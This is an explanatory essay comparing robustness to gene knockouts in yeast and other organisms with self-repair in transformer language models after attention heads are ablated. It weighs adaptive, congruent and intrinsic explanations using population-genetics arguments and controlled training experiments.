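# Is robustness to losing a component selected for, or a by-product? Genes and trained neural networks compared

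## What it means to survive the loss of a component

In biology, robustness is the tendency of a trait to stay much the same when something disturbs the organism, such as a hot day or a mutation. Many organisms can lose a whole gene without visible harm. Researchers have similarly found that they can disable one part of a trained neural network with little change in the network's behavior.

De Visser, Hermisson and colleagues (2003) report in *Evolution and Detection of Genetic Robustness* that up to half of the mutations that destroy a gene in baker's yeast hardly affect fitness in the laboratory. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found something similar in *The Hydra Effect*, where they disabled single attention layers in a language model with 7 billion parameters. When they disabled a layer in the middle of the network, changes in later layers restored about 70 per cent of the support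 for the model's answer that would otherwise have been lost.

Neither result is what we would expect from an economical design. Nobody removes layers from a language model in ordinary use, and a mutation that destroys one particular gene is rare. *Robustness* (Masel and Siegal, 2009) lists three origins that biologists have proposed for the genetic case: an adaptation to mutation, a by-product of adaptation to a varying environment, and an intrinsic property of the system. To choose among them, we need to know what a deletion experiment measures, because losing a part can be harmless for different reasons.

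### Knocking out genes

A knockout is a mutation that abolishes a gene's function. The most complete set of knockouts is in yeast, where a consortium of laboratories replaced each predicted gene, one per strain, with a marker gene for antibiotic resistance. *Phenomics approaches to understand genetic networks and gene function in yeast* reports that about 5,000 of these deletions left a viable strain even in cells with a single set of chromosomes, which have no second copy of the gene, while about 1,000 genes proved essential. *Power provides protection* reports that about one fifth of yeast genes are essential for growth, and that two fifths have knockout effects too small to detect under standard laboratory conditions. This is reasonably consistent with the earlier figure of "up to half" from de Visser and colleagues. Animals tolerate somewhat fewer knockouts. *Insights from human NF-κB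 knockouts* puts the essential share of genes at about 25 per cent in the worm *C. elegans*, 37 per cent in the fruit fly and one third in mice.

Biologists usually measure robustness to the loss of a single gene by the fitness effect of its knockout, which is how much worse the mutant grows or reproduces than the intact strain. If the mutant grows at 98 per cent of the normal rate, the fitness effect is 2 per cent. For a whole trait, de Visser and colleagues use the inverse of the mutational variance, 1/Vm, where Vm is the variance that new mutations introduce into the trait. If new mutations give wing length a variance of 0.02 in one strain of fly and 0.04 in its ancestor, the descendant is twice as robust for that trait. This measure needs a reference, such as the ancestor, because a value of Vm alone is neither high nor low. Comparing different traits is riskier, because Vm is also low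 for a trait that few genes influence, even if nothing buffers it.

### Ablating parts of a transformer

The language models discussed here are transformers, which read text as a string of tokens (words or pieces of words). A transformer gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, as a candidate to come next. A fixed formula turns the logits into probabilities, so raising one logit while the others stay the same makes that token more likely.

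Between the text and the logits, the model carries a long list of numbers for each position in the text. This running list is the residual stream. Each layer reads the stream and adds its own output to it:

stream after the layer = stream before the layer + attention output + MLP output

An attention layer contains several parallel attention heads, each of which brings information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer passes the stream through artificial neurons, handling each position separately. After the last layer, a normalization step divides the stream by a measure of its size, and a final matrix converts the result into logits.

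Ablation is the network counterpart of the knockout. The researcher runs the model but replaces one component's output. Zero ablation substitutes zeros, mean ablation substitutes the component's average output over many inputs, and resample ablation substitutes the component's output on an unrelated text. These substitutes remove different amounts of information. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) treats each of them as an uncalibrated dose of one underlying intervention, which is a good reason not to compare figures across methods too closely.

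Knockout and ablation also differ in how long the system has to adjust. A yeast strain lives without the deleted gene for many generations, during which it adjusts the activity of other genes and sometimes picks up a second mutation that helps. An ablated network's weights stay as training left them, so any compensation must occur within a single pass from text to logits.

### Redundancy, self-repair and irrelevance

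A part can be dispensable because another part was already doing the same job (redundancy), because other parts change what they do once it is gone (self-repair), or because it did nothing under the test conditions (irrelevance). To illustrate the difference, suppose a system needs one unit of some product, any surplus is wasted, and A, B and C are components that might supply it.

| Case | Output with A deleted | Output with B deleted | Output with both deleted | B's own output, before and after A's loss |
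|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy: A and B each make one unit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1, then 1 |
| Self-repair: A makes the unit, and B starts only if A is missing | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, then 1 |
| Irrelevance: C makes the unit, and A and B stand idle | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0, then 0 |

Single deletions give the same result in every row. Deleting A and B together identifies irrelevance, because the output survives only in that case, but it does not distinguish redundancy from self-repair. That requires measuring whether B's output changes when A is deleted. Even a harmless double deletion does not prove that A is irrelevant, because a fourth component might back up both A and B, or A might matter in another environment.

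Geneticists call it synthetic lethality when a cell survives either of two mutations alone but dies with both. *Conserved rules govern genetic interaction degree across species* describes a test of double mutants for about 5.4 million pairs of yeast genes, which found more than 100,000 interactions, or roughly 2 per cent of the pairs. Two genes interact if the effect of mutating both differs from the expected effect. A common expectation is the product of the two single effects, so if one mutant grows at 0.9 of the normal rate and another at 0.8, the double mutant should grow at 0.72. A much sicker double mutant suggests, but does not prove, that each gene was covering for the other. The two genes may lie in parallel pathways that can replace each other, but *Commensurate distances and similar motifs in genetic congruence and protein interaction networks* cautions that they may also belong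 to one essential process that tolerates one injury but not two.

Much of what first looked like robustness in yeast arose because the cells did not need the deleted genes in the conditions tested. *Large-scale 13C-flux analysis reveals mechanistic principles of metabolic network robustness* reports which metabolic reactions yeast uses when it feeds on glucose. Yeast did not need 45 per cent of the known metabolic genes to grow on glucose. Most of these genes encode functions that matter on other diets, so the lack of effect when one is deleted on glucose is not evidence of buffering.

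In *Global analysis of the yeast knockout phenome*, Turco, Chang and colleagues (2023) pooled 14,495 published screens of the yeast knockouts, covering thousands of chemicals and growth conditions. Virtually every gene had a strong effect in at least one screen, meaning that its knockout differed from the typical mutant by more than three standard deviations. The finding is convincing for most genes but weaker for the least consequential tenth, which passed that threshold in fewer than 0.3 per cent of screens. Chance alone would produce a rate of about 0.3 per cent in a bell-shaped distribution. Still, when the yeast literature describes a gene as dispensable, this should be taken to mean only that yeast can do without it in the medium tested.

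The obvious source of real redundancy is gene duplication, which leaves a genome with two copies of a gene that can do similar work. De Visser and colleagues report that knocking out one member of a duplicate pair is 20 per cent more likely to have a weak effect than knocking out a single-copy gene. Consistent with this, Turco and colleagues found in newer data that the genes with the most knockout effects had 2.9 times the odds of lacking a duplicate, compared with the genes with the fewest. But duplicates explain only some of the weak effects, because at least 40 per cent of the yeast genes with very small knockout effects are single-copy, according to 2003 figures from de Visser and colleagues.

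De Visser and colleagues take that 40 per cent as a sign that interactions among unrelated genes may buffer mutations as much as duplicates do, but the count rests on laboratory growth, and some of those single-copy genes may have been idle. When the flux analysis excluded idle metabolic genes, duplicates were the most important mechanism of true robustness, and the rerouting of carbon through alternative pathways contributed about 25 per cent. That result covers only metabolism on one diet, so it does not settle the matter for yeast genes in general. It does show that the apparent importance of each mechanism depends on whether the analysis includes idle genes.

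Some duplicate genes compensate for a loss by responding to it, rather than through redundancy in the strict sense. *Role of Duplicate Genes in Robustness against Deleterious Human Mutations* cites evidence that yeast cells often compensate for a deleted gene by raising the activity of another with a similar sequence. This response resembles self-repair.

The best-studied network example comes from GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone, the model can correctly continue with "Mary". Three attention heads, called name movers, help write that name to the output. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, report that the correct name's logit normally leads the competing name's by 2.57, and that ablating all three heads changes this lead by only 0.28. The loss is made up by eight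 backup heads, which matter little in the intact network but much more once the name movers are gone. Ablating both groups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the two separate ablations.

Gong and colleagues also prove that the problem in the toy table is general. A perfectly dormant backup and a useless component can have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect in the intact model, so no score built from those quantities can distinguish them. They instead measure each candidate's ablation effect twice, once with the main heads present and once with them removed, and rank candidates by how much the effect grows. Given one documented backup head and one other head chosen at random, this method ranks the backup higher about 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best score taken from the intact model. As a control, they removed other trios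 of heads that did similar damage. The real backups then ranked no better than chance, so detecting them depends on which heads are removed rather than on how much damage the removal does.

### Putting a number on self-repair

Because every component adds its output to the residual stream, the final logit of a token is close to a sum of separate contributions. A component's direct effect is its own term in that sum, with all other components held fixed. The total effect of an ablation is the change in the logit when researchers disable the component and let everything after it recompute. McGrath and colleagues found that the total effect was smaller than the direct effect for most prompts and layers. This is surprising because an ablation removes the component's own contribution and may also disrupt later layers that relied on it.

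Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, turn the gap into a measure:

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose an attention head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token, and resample ablation brings this direct effect to about zero, a change of −0.5. If nothing else in the model reacted, the logit would fall by 0.5 and self-repair would be zero. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so the rest of the model has made up for 60 per cent of the loss. If the logit rises by 0.1, self-repair is 0.6, which is more than the head contributed. Rushing and Nanda see such overcorrection on some tokens. If the logit falls by 0.7, self-repair is −0.2, which they treat as downstream breakage, not repair.

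The formula distinguishes redundancy from self-repair, which can't be done by checking only whether the model's answer is still correct. Suppose two heads each add 0.5 to the correct token's score, and that token leads the next-highest one by 0.8. If one head is ablated and no other component changes its output, the lead shrinks to 0.3. The model still gives the right answer, but self-repair is zero. The answer survives because the second head was already contributing and the original lead was larger than the 0.5 lost.

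Rushing and Nanda ablated individual heads in several families of models on ordinary text and found that many heads in later layers undergo self-repair. The repair is usually incomplete, and for a single head it varies greatly from one token to the next. Part of it comes from normalization rather than from other heads or MLP layers. Removing a head's output tends to shrink the residual stream, so normalization divides by a smaller number and every surviving contribution to the logit grows. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30 per cent of self-repair to this effect.

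Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, split the total more finely, using the same kind of name-completion task on GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small. They removed the ten heads that contributed most to the correct name's lead and measured 0.97 logits of repair. Other heads and MLP layers together supplied 0.51 logits by contributing more. Heads that normally suppress the predicted name supplied another 0.32 by suppressing it less once the prediction was weaker. Normalization accounted for the remaining 0.14.

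Those suppressing heads meet the definition of self-repair because their output changes in a way that offsets the loss, but they don't much resemble a spare part that switches on in an emergency. Ahmad and colleagues think this is common. They reduced a component's signal by degrees, rather than deleting it, in four language models. Most of the later components they tracked responded linearly, with no threshold at which a backup switched on. In their account, the opposition is already present in the intact model, and ablation merely releases it. Such a component doesn't need to detect damage, and the network need not have encountered any during training.

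## Three possible origins, and how to tell them apart

Suppose a cell makes 20 units of an enzyme and grows almost as well with 10. It will survive a mutation that halves production, but we can't infer from its survival why it makes so much. The surplus could have arisen in at least three ways.

In one history, mutations often damaged the enzyme's gene, and cells with a surplus suffered less. The robustness is then adaptive, meaning that it evolved because it reduces the harm done by mutations. De Visser and colleagues calculate the advantage of a buffering gene as the total harm of the mutations it buffers, minus any harm from the gene itself. In another history, the enzyme worked at half speed on hot days, when a cell making only 10 units would have run short. Selection favoured the surplus because of the heat, and the surplus also protected against mutation. This is congruent robustness,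 a side effect of selection for robustness to a disturbance that organisms do not inherit. In the last history, selection for fast growth alone raised production. Each extra unit of enzyme sped up growth a little less than the one before, until adding or losing some made almost no difference. This robustness is intrinsic, a by-product of selection for the enzyme's ordinary function.

Around 1930, biologists took the same three positions in a dispute over dominance, or why one working copy of a gene is often enough. R. A. Fisher held the adaptive view, J. B. S. Haldane the congruent view and Sewall Wright the intrinsic view.

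Biologists define these origins differently. Tawfeeq, Voordeckers and colleagues (2024), in *Mutational robustness and the role of buffer genes in evolvability*, count robustness that evolved in response to environmental change as adaptive, so "adaptive" robustness may have evolved in response to heat, for example, rather than mutation. Payne and Wagner (2015), in *Mechanisms of mutational robustness in transcriptional regulation*, widen the intrinsic category to include random processes. For example, a stretch of DNA that controls a gene may contain many weak binding sites for a regulatory protein, instead of a few strong ones, because far more DNA sequences bind weakly than strongly. The extra sites make the gene's control more robust, even if selection did not favour them.

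### The plateau of working genotypes

De Visser and colleagues compare the three origins by imagining every possible version of a gene network as a point on a landscape. The versions that work form a high plateau, and those that fail lie off its edge. Suppose the landscape is a grid and a mutation moves an organism's offspring one square north, south, east or west at random. Two of the four possible steps lead off the edge where the plateau is a corridor one square wide, but none do deep inside a broad region. If one offspring in 100 carries a mutation, parents in the corridor lose 0.5 per cent of their offspring and parents in the interior lose none, even though the parents are equally healthy.

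If most of the plateau is narrow, a population will probably first reach it at a narrow part. Adaptive robustness evolves if the population then shifts towards the wide parts because lineages there lose fewer offspring to mutation. Environmental disturbance changes the shape of the plateau. If every square along the edge stops working on a hot day, the corridor disappears and only the interior remains. The survivors are then organisms that mutation is also unlikely to harm, which is called congruence. If the plateau is wide almost everywhere, the population is robust as soon as it arrives, and the robustness is intrinsic.

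The picture suits small mutations better than knockouts. A knockout may be a long jump across the landscape, so it could move a population off the plateau even when small mutations would not. Similarly, a neural network that tolerates slight noise in a component's output may not tolerate that component's ablation.

### Selection for and selection of

The philosopher Elliott Sober's distinction between selection for a trait and selection of a trait makes the classification more exact. There is selection for a trait if having it causes organisms to survive and reproduce better, and selection of a trait if the organisms that have it do better on average, whatever the reason (Sober 2008, *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*).

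His illustration was his young son's toy, in a 1984 passage that the blog Hodges' Model (2017) reproduces. The toy is a closed cylinder containing a stack of discs whose holes get smaller towards the bottom. Shaking it sorts balls by size, with the smallest ending up at the bottom. Balls of the same size also have the same colour, and the smallest are black. The toy selects for small balls, because size determines which balls pass through. There is selection of black balls but not selection for blackness, because a small white ball would fall to the bottom and a large black one would not.

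With adaptive robustness, tolerance of mutation corresponds to size. With intrinsic robustness it corresponds to colour, and the function itself corresponds to size.

Congruence is harder to place because selection favours robustness, but not robustness to mutation. In the enzyme example, a single surplus protects against both heat and mutation, so the two kinds of robustness are not separate features like size and colour. Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, defines a trait as an adaptation for a task if it evolved because there was selection for it, and there was selection for it because it performed that task. By this definition, the surplus in the congruent history is an adaptation for withstanding heat but not for withstanding mutation, although it does both.

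This also means the answer can be a matter of degree. If the surplus saved 5 per cent of offspring from heat and 0.01 per cent from mutation, both effects helped it spread, but protection from heat accounts for nearly all of the spread.

### What "selected for" can mean in training

Training adjusts a network's parameters to reduce the loss, a measure of how wrong its outputs are. Each training step moves the parameters slightly in the direction opposite to the gradient, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Training selects for tolerance of missing components if the training loss is measured while components are missing or perturbed, because parameters that let the damaged network do well then have a lower loss. Dropout, for example, sets randomly chosen units to zero at each step.

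A network with two components shows the difference. Let their outputs be a and b, and suppose the two should add up to 1. Ordinary training uses the loss

(a + b − 1)²

Now suppose that a fraction p of training steps leave out one component, each equally often. The average loss becomes

(1 − p)(a + b − 1)² + (p/2)(a − 1)² + (p/2)(b − 1)²

Under the ordinary loss, every pair that adds up to 1 is perfect. These pairs form the plateau, and the gradient does not push towards any particular one. It always changes a and b by the same amount, so the gap between them never changes. If training begins at 0.8 and 0, it ends at 0.9 and 0.1, and removing the larger component leaves an output of only 0.1. If half of the training steps leave out a component, the loss is lowest when a and b are both 0.6. Removing either one then leaves an output of 0.6, but the intact network produces 1.2, which is too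 high.

The three origins have fairly direct counterparts in trained neural networks. Adaptive robustness arises when training removes components. Congruent robustness arises when training includes some other disturbance, such as noise, and learning to tolerate that disturbance also makes the network tolerate removal. Intrinsic robustness arises when training measures the loss only on the intact, undisturbed network.

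But the comparison with natural selection fails, partly because Sober's definitions compare organisms within a population, and there is usually only one network, with no rivals that differ in the trait. "Selected for" must then refer to what moved the parameters. This is easier to examine than the evolutionary past, because a researcher can calculate how much of each gradient came from steps with a component missing. Comparing the network with a rival requires a separate training run.

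The gradient is also directed, unlike mutation. Each training step computes which small changes would reduce the loss and makes them. In a population, a more robust variant has to arise by chance, and if the population is small, chance can also outweigh the variant's slight advantage. A weak but steady pressure can therefore produce tolerance in a network where natural selection would probably fail to.

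The most important difference is that training may never delete a whole component. Mutations destroy genes at some rate in every natural population, so a biologist can argue that selection for tolerating gene loss was too weak to matter, but not that it was absent. If no training step ever removed an attention head, there was no selection for tolerance of losing one, even if the finished model tolerates it well. Congruent and intrinsic explanations are still possible. Each training step uses only a sample of the data, which adds noise to the parameters and may favour settings that small changes do not upset, though this is closer to mild noise than to the removal of a head.

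### Four marks of a selected origin

If each origin acted alone, robustness to component loss should respond to changes in a system's history as follows.

| Change in the history | Adaptive | Congruent | Intrinsic |
|---|---|---|---|
| More mutation, or more removal of components in training | Rises | Little change | Little change |
| More environmental disturbance, or more noise in training | Little change | Rises | Little change |
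| Neither pressure present | Absent | Absent | Present |
| Buffering has a cost | Can persist | Can persist | Persists only if the function needs it |

**Robustness rises with the rate of the perturbation.** According to de Visser and colleagues, the advantage of buffering against mutations is proportional to the mutation rate in most situations. The harm each mutation does matters little, because selection removes the more harmful mutants faster, leaving fewer to benefit from buffering. They describe a simulation in which digital organisms evolved for 1,000 generations at a high or a low mutation rate. The high-rate populations ended up on lower but flatter fitness peaks, so they were less fit but more robust to mutations.

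The simulation is good evidence that mutation can produce robustness, but it does not show that mutation did so in any particular species. Species with different mutation rates also differ in population size and way of life. In networks, raising the dropout rate makes damage more frequent but also leaves less of the network available at each step.

**Robustness is specific to the disturbances encountered.** Selection can favour tolerance only of disturbances that occur, so a system should cope better with familiar than unfamiliar damage. De Visser and colleagues cite work on fruit flies in which Hsp90, a protein that helps other proteins fold, kept bristle number and wing veins stable against changes in the external environment but not against random variation in development.

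Almost any failure to find robustness can be explained away by supposing that the robustness is specific to disturbances that weren't tested. Richard Lenski's group let the bacterium *E. coli* adapt to a simple laboratory environment for 10,000 generations, then inserted 12 random mutations into both the evolved strain and its ancestor. The mutations did no less harm in the evolved strain. Robustness may not have evolved, or it may have evolved only against the kinds of mutation that the bacteria normally encounter, which do not include these insertions. A lack of specificity doesn't rule out selection either, because congruence depends on protection against one disturbance extending to another.

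**If robustness has an adaptive origin, it should be absent where the pressure is absent.** This is the most useful sign for networks, because a researcher can set the rate of component removal to exactly zero. If robustness still develops, removal was not necessary for it. That result counts against an adaptive origin but does not establish an intrinsic one, because a network trained without dropout may still have been exposed to other noise. It also does not show whether dropout adds robustness in networks trained with it. The comparison is weaker in biology, because mutation never stops and robustness that evolved under an earlier pressure may outlast that pressure.

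**Robustness persists despite a disadvantage.** A by-product that has a large disadvantage and is easily lost should tend to disappear. De Visser and colleagues would regard a buffering mechanism with such a disadvantage, or one with no other function, as excellent evidence for an adaptive or congruent origin. However, this evidence cannot distinguish an adaptive origin from a congruent one, and it is difficult to show that a mechanism has no other function. GroEL, another protein that helps others fold, illustrates this difficulty. In *E. coli* that had accumulated mutations for 3,240 generations and lost almost half their fitness, producing extra GroEL restored much of it, but only in a rich medium. That suggests that producing extra GroEL has a disadvantage. But heat-shock proteins like GroEL often do vital work in undisturbed cells too, which could explain why cells keep them.

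Selection for robustness does not always make robust organisms more common. Jeler, in *Trait-centered vs. fitness-centered definitions of natural selection*, discusses Sober's example of two types of organism, one more vulnerable to disease and the other to predators. The two risks balance exactly, so neither type has an overall advantage, even though there is selection against vulnerability to each. Similarly, if a buffer's benefit exactly matched its harm to fitness, there would be selection for the robustness it provides, but the buffer's frequency would not change.

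### The missing reference

All four marks require a comparison. To say that robustness evolved, we need to know how sensitive the trait was before, or how sensitive it would have become without the pressure. Comparative biologists seldom have either an ancestor or a control to measure.

Indirect measures of robustness can mislead. De Visser and colleagues discuss a study of five fruit-fly traits in which randomly inserted DNA caused less variation in the traits that mattered more for fitness. The researchers who ran the study took this as evidence that selection had buffered the important traits. A critic replied that fewer genes might affect those traits, in which case random insertions would alter them less often even without buffering.

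An older method looks for hidden genetic variation. Researchers expose flies to a heat shock or a major mutation, and a trait that hardly varied in the wild starts to vary from fly to fly. The shock or mutation may have disrupted something that buffered the trait, or it may have changed which genes affect the trait. Suppose that ten genes affect the trait in normal conditions and ten different genes affect it after a heat shock. Selection in normal conditions has removed harmful variants of the first ten, while variants of the other ten have accumulated because they had no effect on it. A heat shock will then increase the variation, even though the trait depends on as many genes as before and was no more robust to new mutations in normal conditions.

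Work on Hsp90 in yeast shows that these origins can be hard to tell apart in practice. Tawfeeq and colleagues describe an experiment that compared natural strains with laboratory strains that had accumulated new mutations under little selection. Hsp90 buffered the genetic variation in the natural strains, as earlier studies had found. In the laboratory strains, blocking Hsp90 reduced visible variation instead of increasing it. The researchers concluded that selection had preferentially kept the variants that Hsp90 happens to buffer, which made Hsp90 look like a general protection against mutation.

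In *Evolution of Phenotypic Robustness*, Hermisson and Wagner describe the comparison needed to test each origin. For an adaptive origin, they compare a genotype with its mutational neighbours that produce the same trait and are at least as fit. If the genotype is less sensitive than these neighbours, a direct benefit to the trait cannot explain the difference. On the plateau, this means comparing the interior with the corridor. An intrinsically robust genotype is no less sensitive than such neighbours; it is less sensitive only than ancestors with a different trait. To account for congruence, they further restrict the comparison to genotypes that are equally robust to other disturbances. If genotypes that are equally robust to heat no longer differ in robustness to mutation, robustness to heat is the better explanation.

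These comparisons are difficult in nature but feasible in network training. A researcher can train two networks from the same parameters on the same data in the same order, removing components in only one. Comparing the two when their intact losses are equal keeps general ability from being mistaken for robustness. Saved copies from earlier in training can serve as the ancestors that biologists lack and show when robustness appeared. Intrinsic robustness should appear along with the ability it protects, while de Visser and colleagues expect adaptive robustness to accumulate mainly after a trait has reached its best value. Timing alone is not decisive because, as Hermisson and Wagner point out, a trait and its buffering can evolve in parallel when the same genes affect both. A large model released to the public rarely comes with a counterpart trained under the other conditions, so research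 on such models often lacks a reference for comparison, as comparative biology does.

Comparing networks of different sizes requires particular care. Hermisson and Wagner warn that as more genes share control of a trait, each mutation may matter less without the trait as a whole becoming more robust. Suppose four attention heads each add 2 to the score of the correct answer in one model, and eight heads each add 1 in another. Ablating one head lowers the score by 2 in the first model and by 1 in the second, so the second looks more robust. But if every head had a 10 per cent chance of failing, the score would fall by an average of 0.8 in both.

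### Mixed origins and later maintenance

The three origins can combine. A function may inherently tolerate some loss, a variable environment may favour more tolerance, and frequent mutation may add a little. When a control experiment removes one of these causes and some robustness remains, the amount that disappeared measures what that cause contributed under those conditions. These contributions may not add up to the total robustness if one cause can substitute for another.

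Robustness can also arise for one reason and persist for another. Gene duplication is a copying accident, and Payne and Wagner note that the two copies are often redundant from the start, so this redundancy did not arise because a spare was useful. Selection could later preserve it if organisms that lost the spare did worse, but Payne and Wagner think the advantage is too small for selection to do this in most populations.

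Origin and maintenance are easier to separate in networks, because a researcher can switch a pressure on or off at any point in training. If a network trained with component removal stays tolerant long after the removals stop, the removals may have produced the tolerance but are not needed to maintain it. A network may also become tolerant without any removals. If it then loses that tolerance in further ordinary training, while an identical copy trained with removals keeps it, selection is maintaining tolerance that it did not produce.

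## When natural selection favours tolerance of mutations

Natural selection spreads a protection against mutation only if its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Biologists can estimate the benefits from the mutation rate. Based on these estimates, selection for robustness is much more plausible in viruses and bacteria than in animals, and more plausible for robustness to small changes within a gene than to the loss of a whole gene.

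### What a buffer is worth

When a trait is already close to its best value, almost every mutation that affects it makes it worse. The adaptive argument is that a gene that reduces the effects of mutations, called a buffer, should therefore help its carriers. A buffer helps only those carriers that also have a mutation it can buffer, so its advantage depends on how common these mutants are and how much harm it prevents in each one.

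These two quantities pull in opposite directions. Suppose a harmful mutation arises in a fraction u of offspring each generation and lowers reproduction by a fraction s. Selection removes about a fraction s of the mutants per generation, so their frequency settles where removals balance new arrivals, at about u/s. A buffer that removes all of the harm then gives its average carrier an advantage of

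(u/s) × s = u

The severity s has cancelled out. If u is 1 in 100,000 and the mutation halves reproduction, mutants make up 1 in 50,000 of the population, and a buffer restores the 50 per cent of reproduction that each would lose. If the mutation reduces reproduction by only 1 per cent, mutants make up 1 in 1,000, and the buffer restores 1 per cent for each. The average advantage is 0.00001 in both cases. Heat is different, because heatwaves do not become rarer when they kill more organisms.

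If a buffer protects against mutations with a total rate of U and reduces its carriers' reproduction by a fraction c, its net advantage is about U − c.

Chance also changes how common a gene is, especially in small populations. According to de Visser and colleagues, selection for a buffer is effective only if the population size exceeds about 1/U. A buffer with an advantage of 0.001 therefore needs a population of more than about a thousand, and one with an advantage of 0.000001 needs more than about a million. They cite one model in which small populations evolve robustness anyway, because harmful mutations build up by chance and make protection more beneficial than the mutation rate alone would suggest.

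Whether selection favours a buffer also depends on how organisms reproduce. Sex and recombination move a buffer into new genetic backgrounds, some of which carry harmful mutations from other families, and the buffer gains an immediate advantage by reducing their harm. In a clonal population, the buffer stays in the lineage where it arose. Unmutated members of that lineage reproduce no faster than their rivals. Mutated members do better than they would without the buffer, but if it only halves the harm, selection still eventually eliminates their descendants unless a further mutation reverses the first. De Visser and colleagues therefore expect buffers that otherwise lower fitness to evolve in clonal populations only where mutations are frequent and often reversed.

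*Balancing Robustness and Evolvability* (Lenski, Barrick and Ofria, 2006) describes two studies of evolving computational systems in which sexual populations became more robust to single mutations than clonal populations with the same mutation rate. It is less clear how much recombination is needed, and de Visser and colleagues call its effect at intermediate rates controversial.

### One spare gene, or protection for a thousand

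If mutations disable a particular gene in one offspring per million, a perfect backup for that gene raises fitness by at most one part in a million. Even if the backup has no disadvantage, selection would need about 9 million generations to raise its frequency from 1 to 99 per cent, and could do so only in a population well above a million. If making the spare protein slows growth by 1 part in 100,000, this disadvantage is ten times the benefit, and selection removes the backup.

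If a different mechanism protects 1,000 such genes and reduces fitness by the same amount, its benefit is 0.001, a hundred times that reduction. It then spreads from 1 to 99 per cent of the population in only about 9,000 generations. A population of a few thousand may be large enough for selection to spread it.

Fisher's adaptive theory of dominance concerns mutations in one gene at a time, and the main argument against it was that selection at a single gene is weak. That argument applies much less to chaperones, proteins such as Hsp90 and GroEL that help many others fold. In principle, the selective advantage of such a buffer could be as large as the harmful mutation rate of the entire genome.

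No single mechanism is likely to come close to that limit. De Visser and colleagues note that survival depends on several fairly independent sets of genes, and one mechanism would have to protect them all. A feedback loop can buffer several genes if their products feed into the same pathway, but not genes elsewhere. In theoretical models, even within a single trait, the most frequently mutating parts become robust at the expense of parts that mutate less, and the trait as a whole can become less robust.

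A large potential advantage also does not show that chaperones evolved because they buffer mutations. Tawfeeq and colleagues report that few studies have tested whether buffer genes protect against new mutations, and that researchers dispute whether any gene does. They also describe experiments in which bacteria accumulated mutations largely without selection, and heavily mutated cells contained higher levels of two chaperones. Since selection had little influence in those experiments, the increase may be a cell's ordinary response to misfolded proteins rather than an evolved defence against mutation.

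### Why large populations settle among robust genotypes

Selection can also favour robustness without a separate buffer gene. In *Neutral Evolution of Mutational Robustness*, Van Nimwegen, Crutchfield and Huynen considered a network of equally fit genotypes connected by single mutations. Genotypes outside this neutral network are much less fit. They asked where on the network a population ends up when selection does not directly favour any of its genotypes over the others.

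The smallest useful example has three genotypes. Suppose that an organism has two copies of a gene and needs at least one of them to work. The viable genotypes form a line:

only the first copy works – both work – only the second works

For now, assume that a mutation is as likely to repair a broken copy as to break a working one. The middle genotype has two viable neighbours. Each end genotype has only one, because its other mutation leaves no working copy. If the population were spread evenly across the three genotypes, the average number of viable neighbours would be (1 + 2 + 1)/3, or 1.33.

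A large population does not stay evenly spread. The middle genotype receives mutants from both ends, while each end receives mutants only from the middle. Let m be the share of the population in the middle and e the share at each end. At equilibrium, each genotype's share is proportional to the combined share of its viable neighbours:

λm = 2e  and  λe = m

Substituting the second equation into the first gives λ² = 2, so λ is about 1.41. The middle then holds 41.4 per cent of the population and each end holds 29.3 per cent. The average number of viable neighbours is 0.586 × 1 + 0.414 × 2, which is also about 1.41. The population has become more robust even though all three genotypes are equally fit, because lineages near the middle lose fewer offspring to mutation.

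Van Nimwegen and colleagues proved that this works for any connected neutral network. They write the network as a matrix with a 1 for each pair of neighbours and a 0 for every other pair. The matrix's principal eigenvector gives the equilibrium shares, and its largest eigenvalue gives the average number of viable neighbours. Neither depends on the exact mutation rate or on how unfit the genotypes outside the network are.

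Selection favours tolerance only when the population is large and varied enough, which requires population size times mutation rate, Mμ, to be much greater than 1. When Mμ is far below 1, nearly all members share one genotype at any time. A harmful mutant disappears, and a harmless one occasionally takes over by chance. The population then moves randomly from genotype to genotype and spends equal time at each, so the average in the example returns to 1.33.

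They tested the theory by simulating RNA molecules of 18 letters, which replicated quickly only if they folded into a target shape. The neutral network contained 51,028 sequences. Each had 54 possible single-letter mutants, of which 12.0 on average kept the shape. The theory predicted that this average would rise to 15.7 in a large population, 31 per cent higher than if the population were spread evenly over the network. Simulated populations of 10,000 molecules converged on the predicted value whether they started from fragile or robust sequences. The full effect required an Mμ of about 500, and it disappeared when Mμ was below 1.

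But the three-genotype example is too favourable to the spare gene, because mutations break genes far more easily than they repair them, and a deleted gene hardly ever returns. Suppose instead that each working copy breaks at rate u and is never repaired. A clonal organism with two working copies passes both on to a fraction 1 − 2u of its offspring, while an organism with one working copy passes it on to 1 − u. The share of the population with two copies therefore shrinks towards zero, even if carrying the spare does not reduce fitness. The neutral-network result is a good argument for robustness to small, reversible changes in a gene's sequence, but a poor one for the retention of whole spare genes.

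Selection for robustness also requires that robustness be inherited. *Fundamental Properties of the Evolution of Mutational Robustness* (2015) shows that robustness cannot evolve under "house of cards" mutation, in which a mutant's fitness is unrelated to its parent's, so a lineage cannot stay among genotypes that tolerate mutation. The paper also shows that a genotype's number of viable neighbours does not by itself predict where a population will settle. In one example with 63 equally fit genotypes, 62 had only viable neighbours, but a genotype's share of the population still depended on its position in the network.

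### A test with real proteins

Bloom, Lu and colleagues (2007), in *Evolution favors protein mutational robustness in sufficiently large populations*, tested the prediction with a cytochrome P450, an enzyme that adds oxygen to other molecules. They evolved the gene in the laboratory with an average of 1.4 new mutations per copy per generation. To survive, a mutant had to retain at least 75 per cent of the original enzyme activity. Activity above that threshold gave no further advantage, so the procedure did not select directly for robustness.

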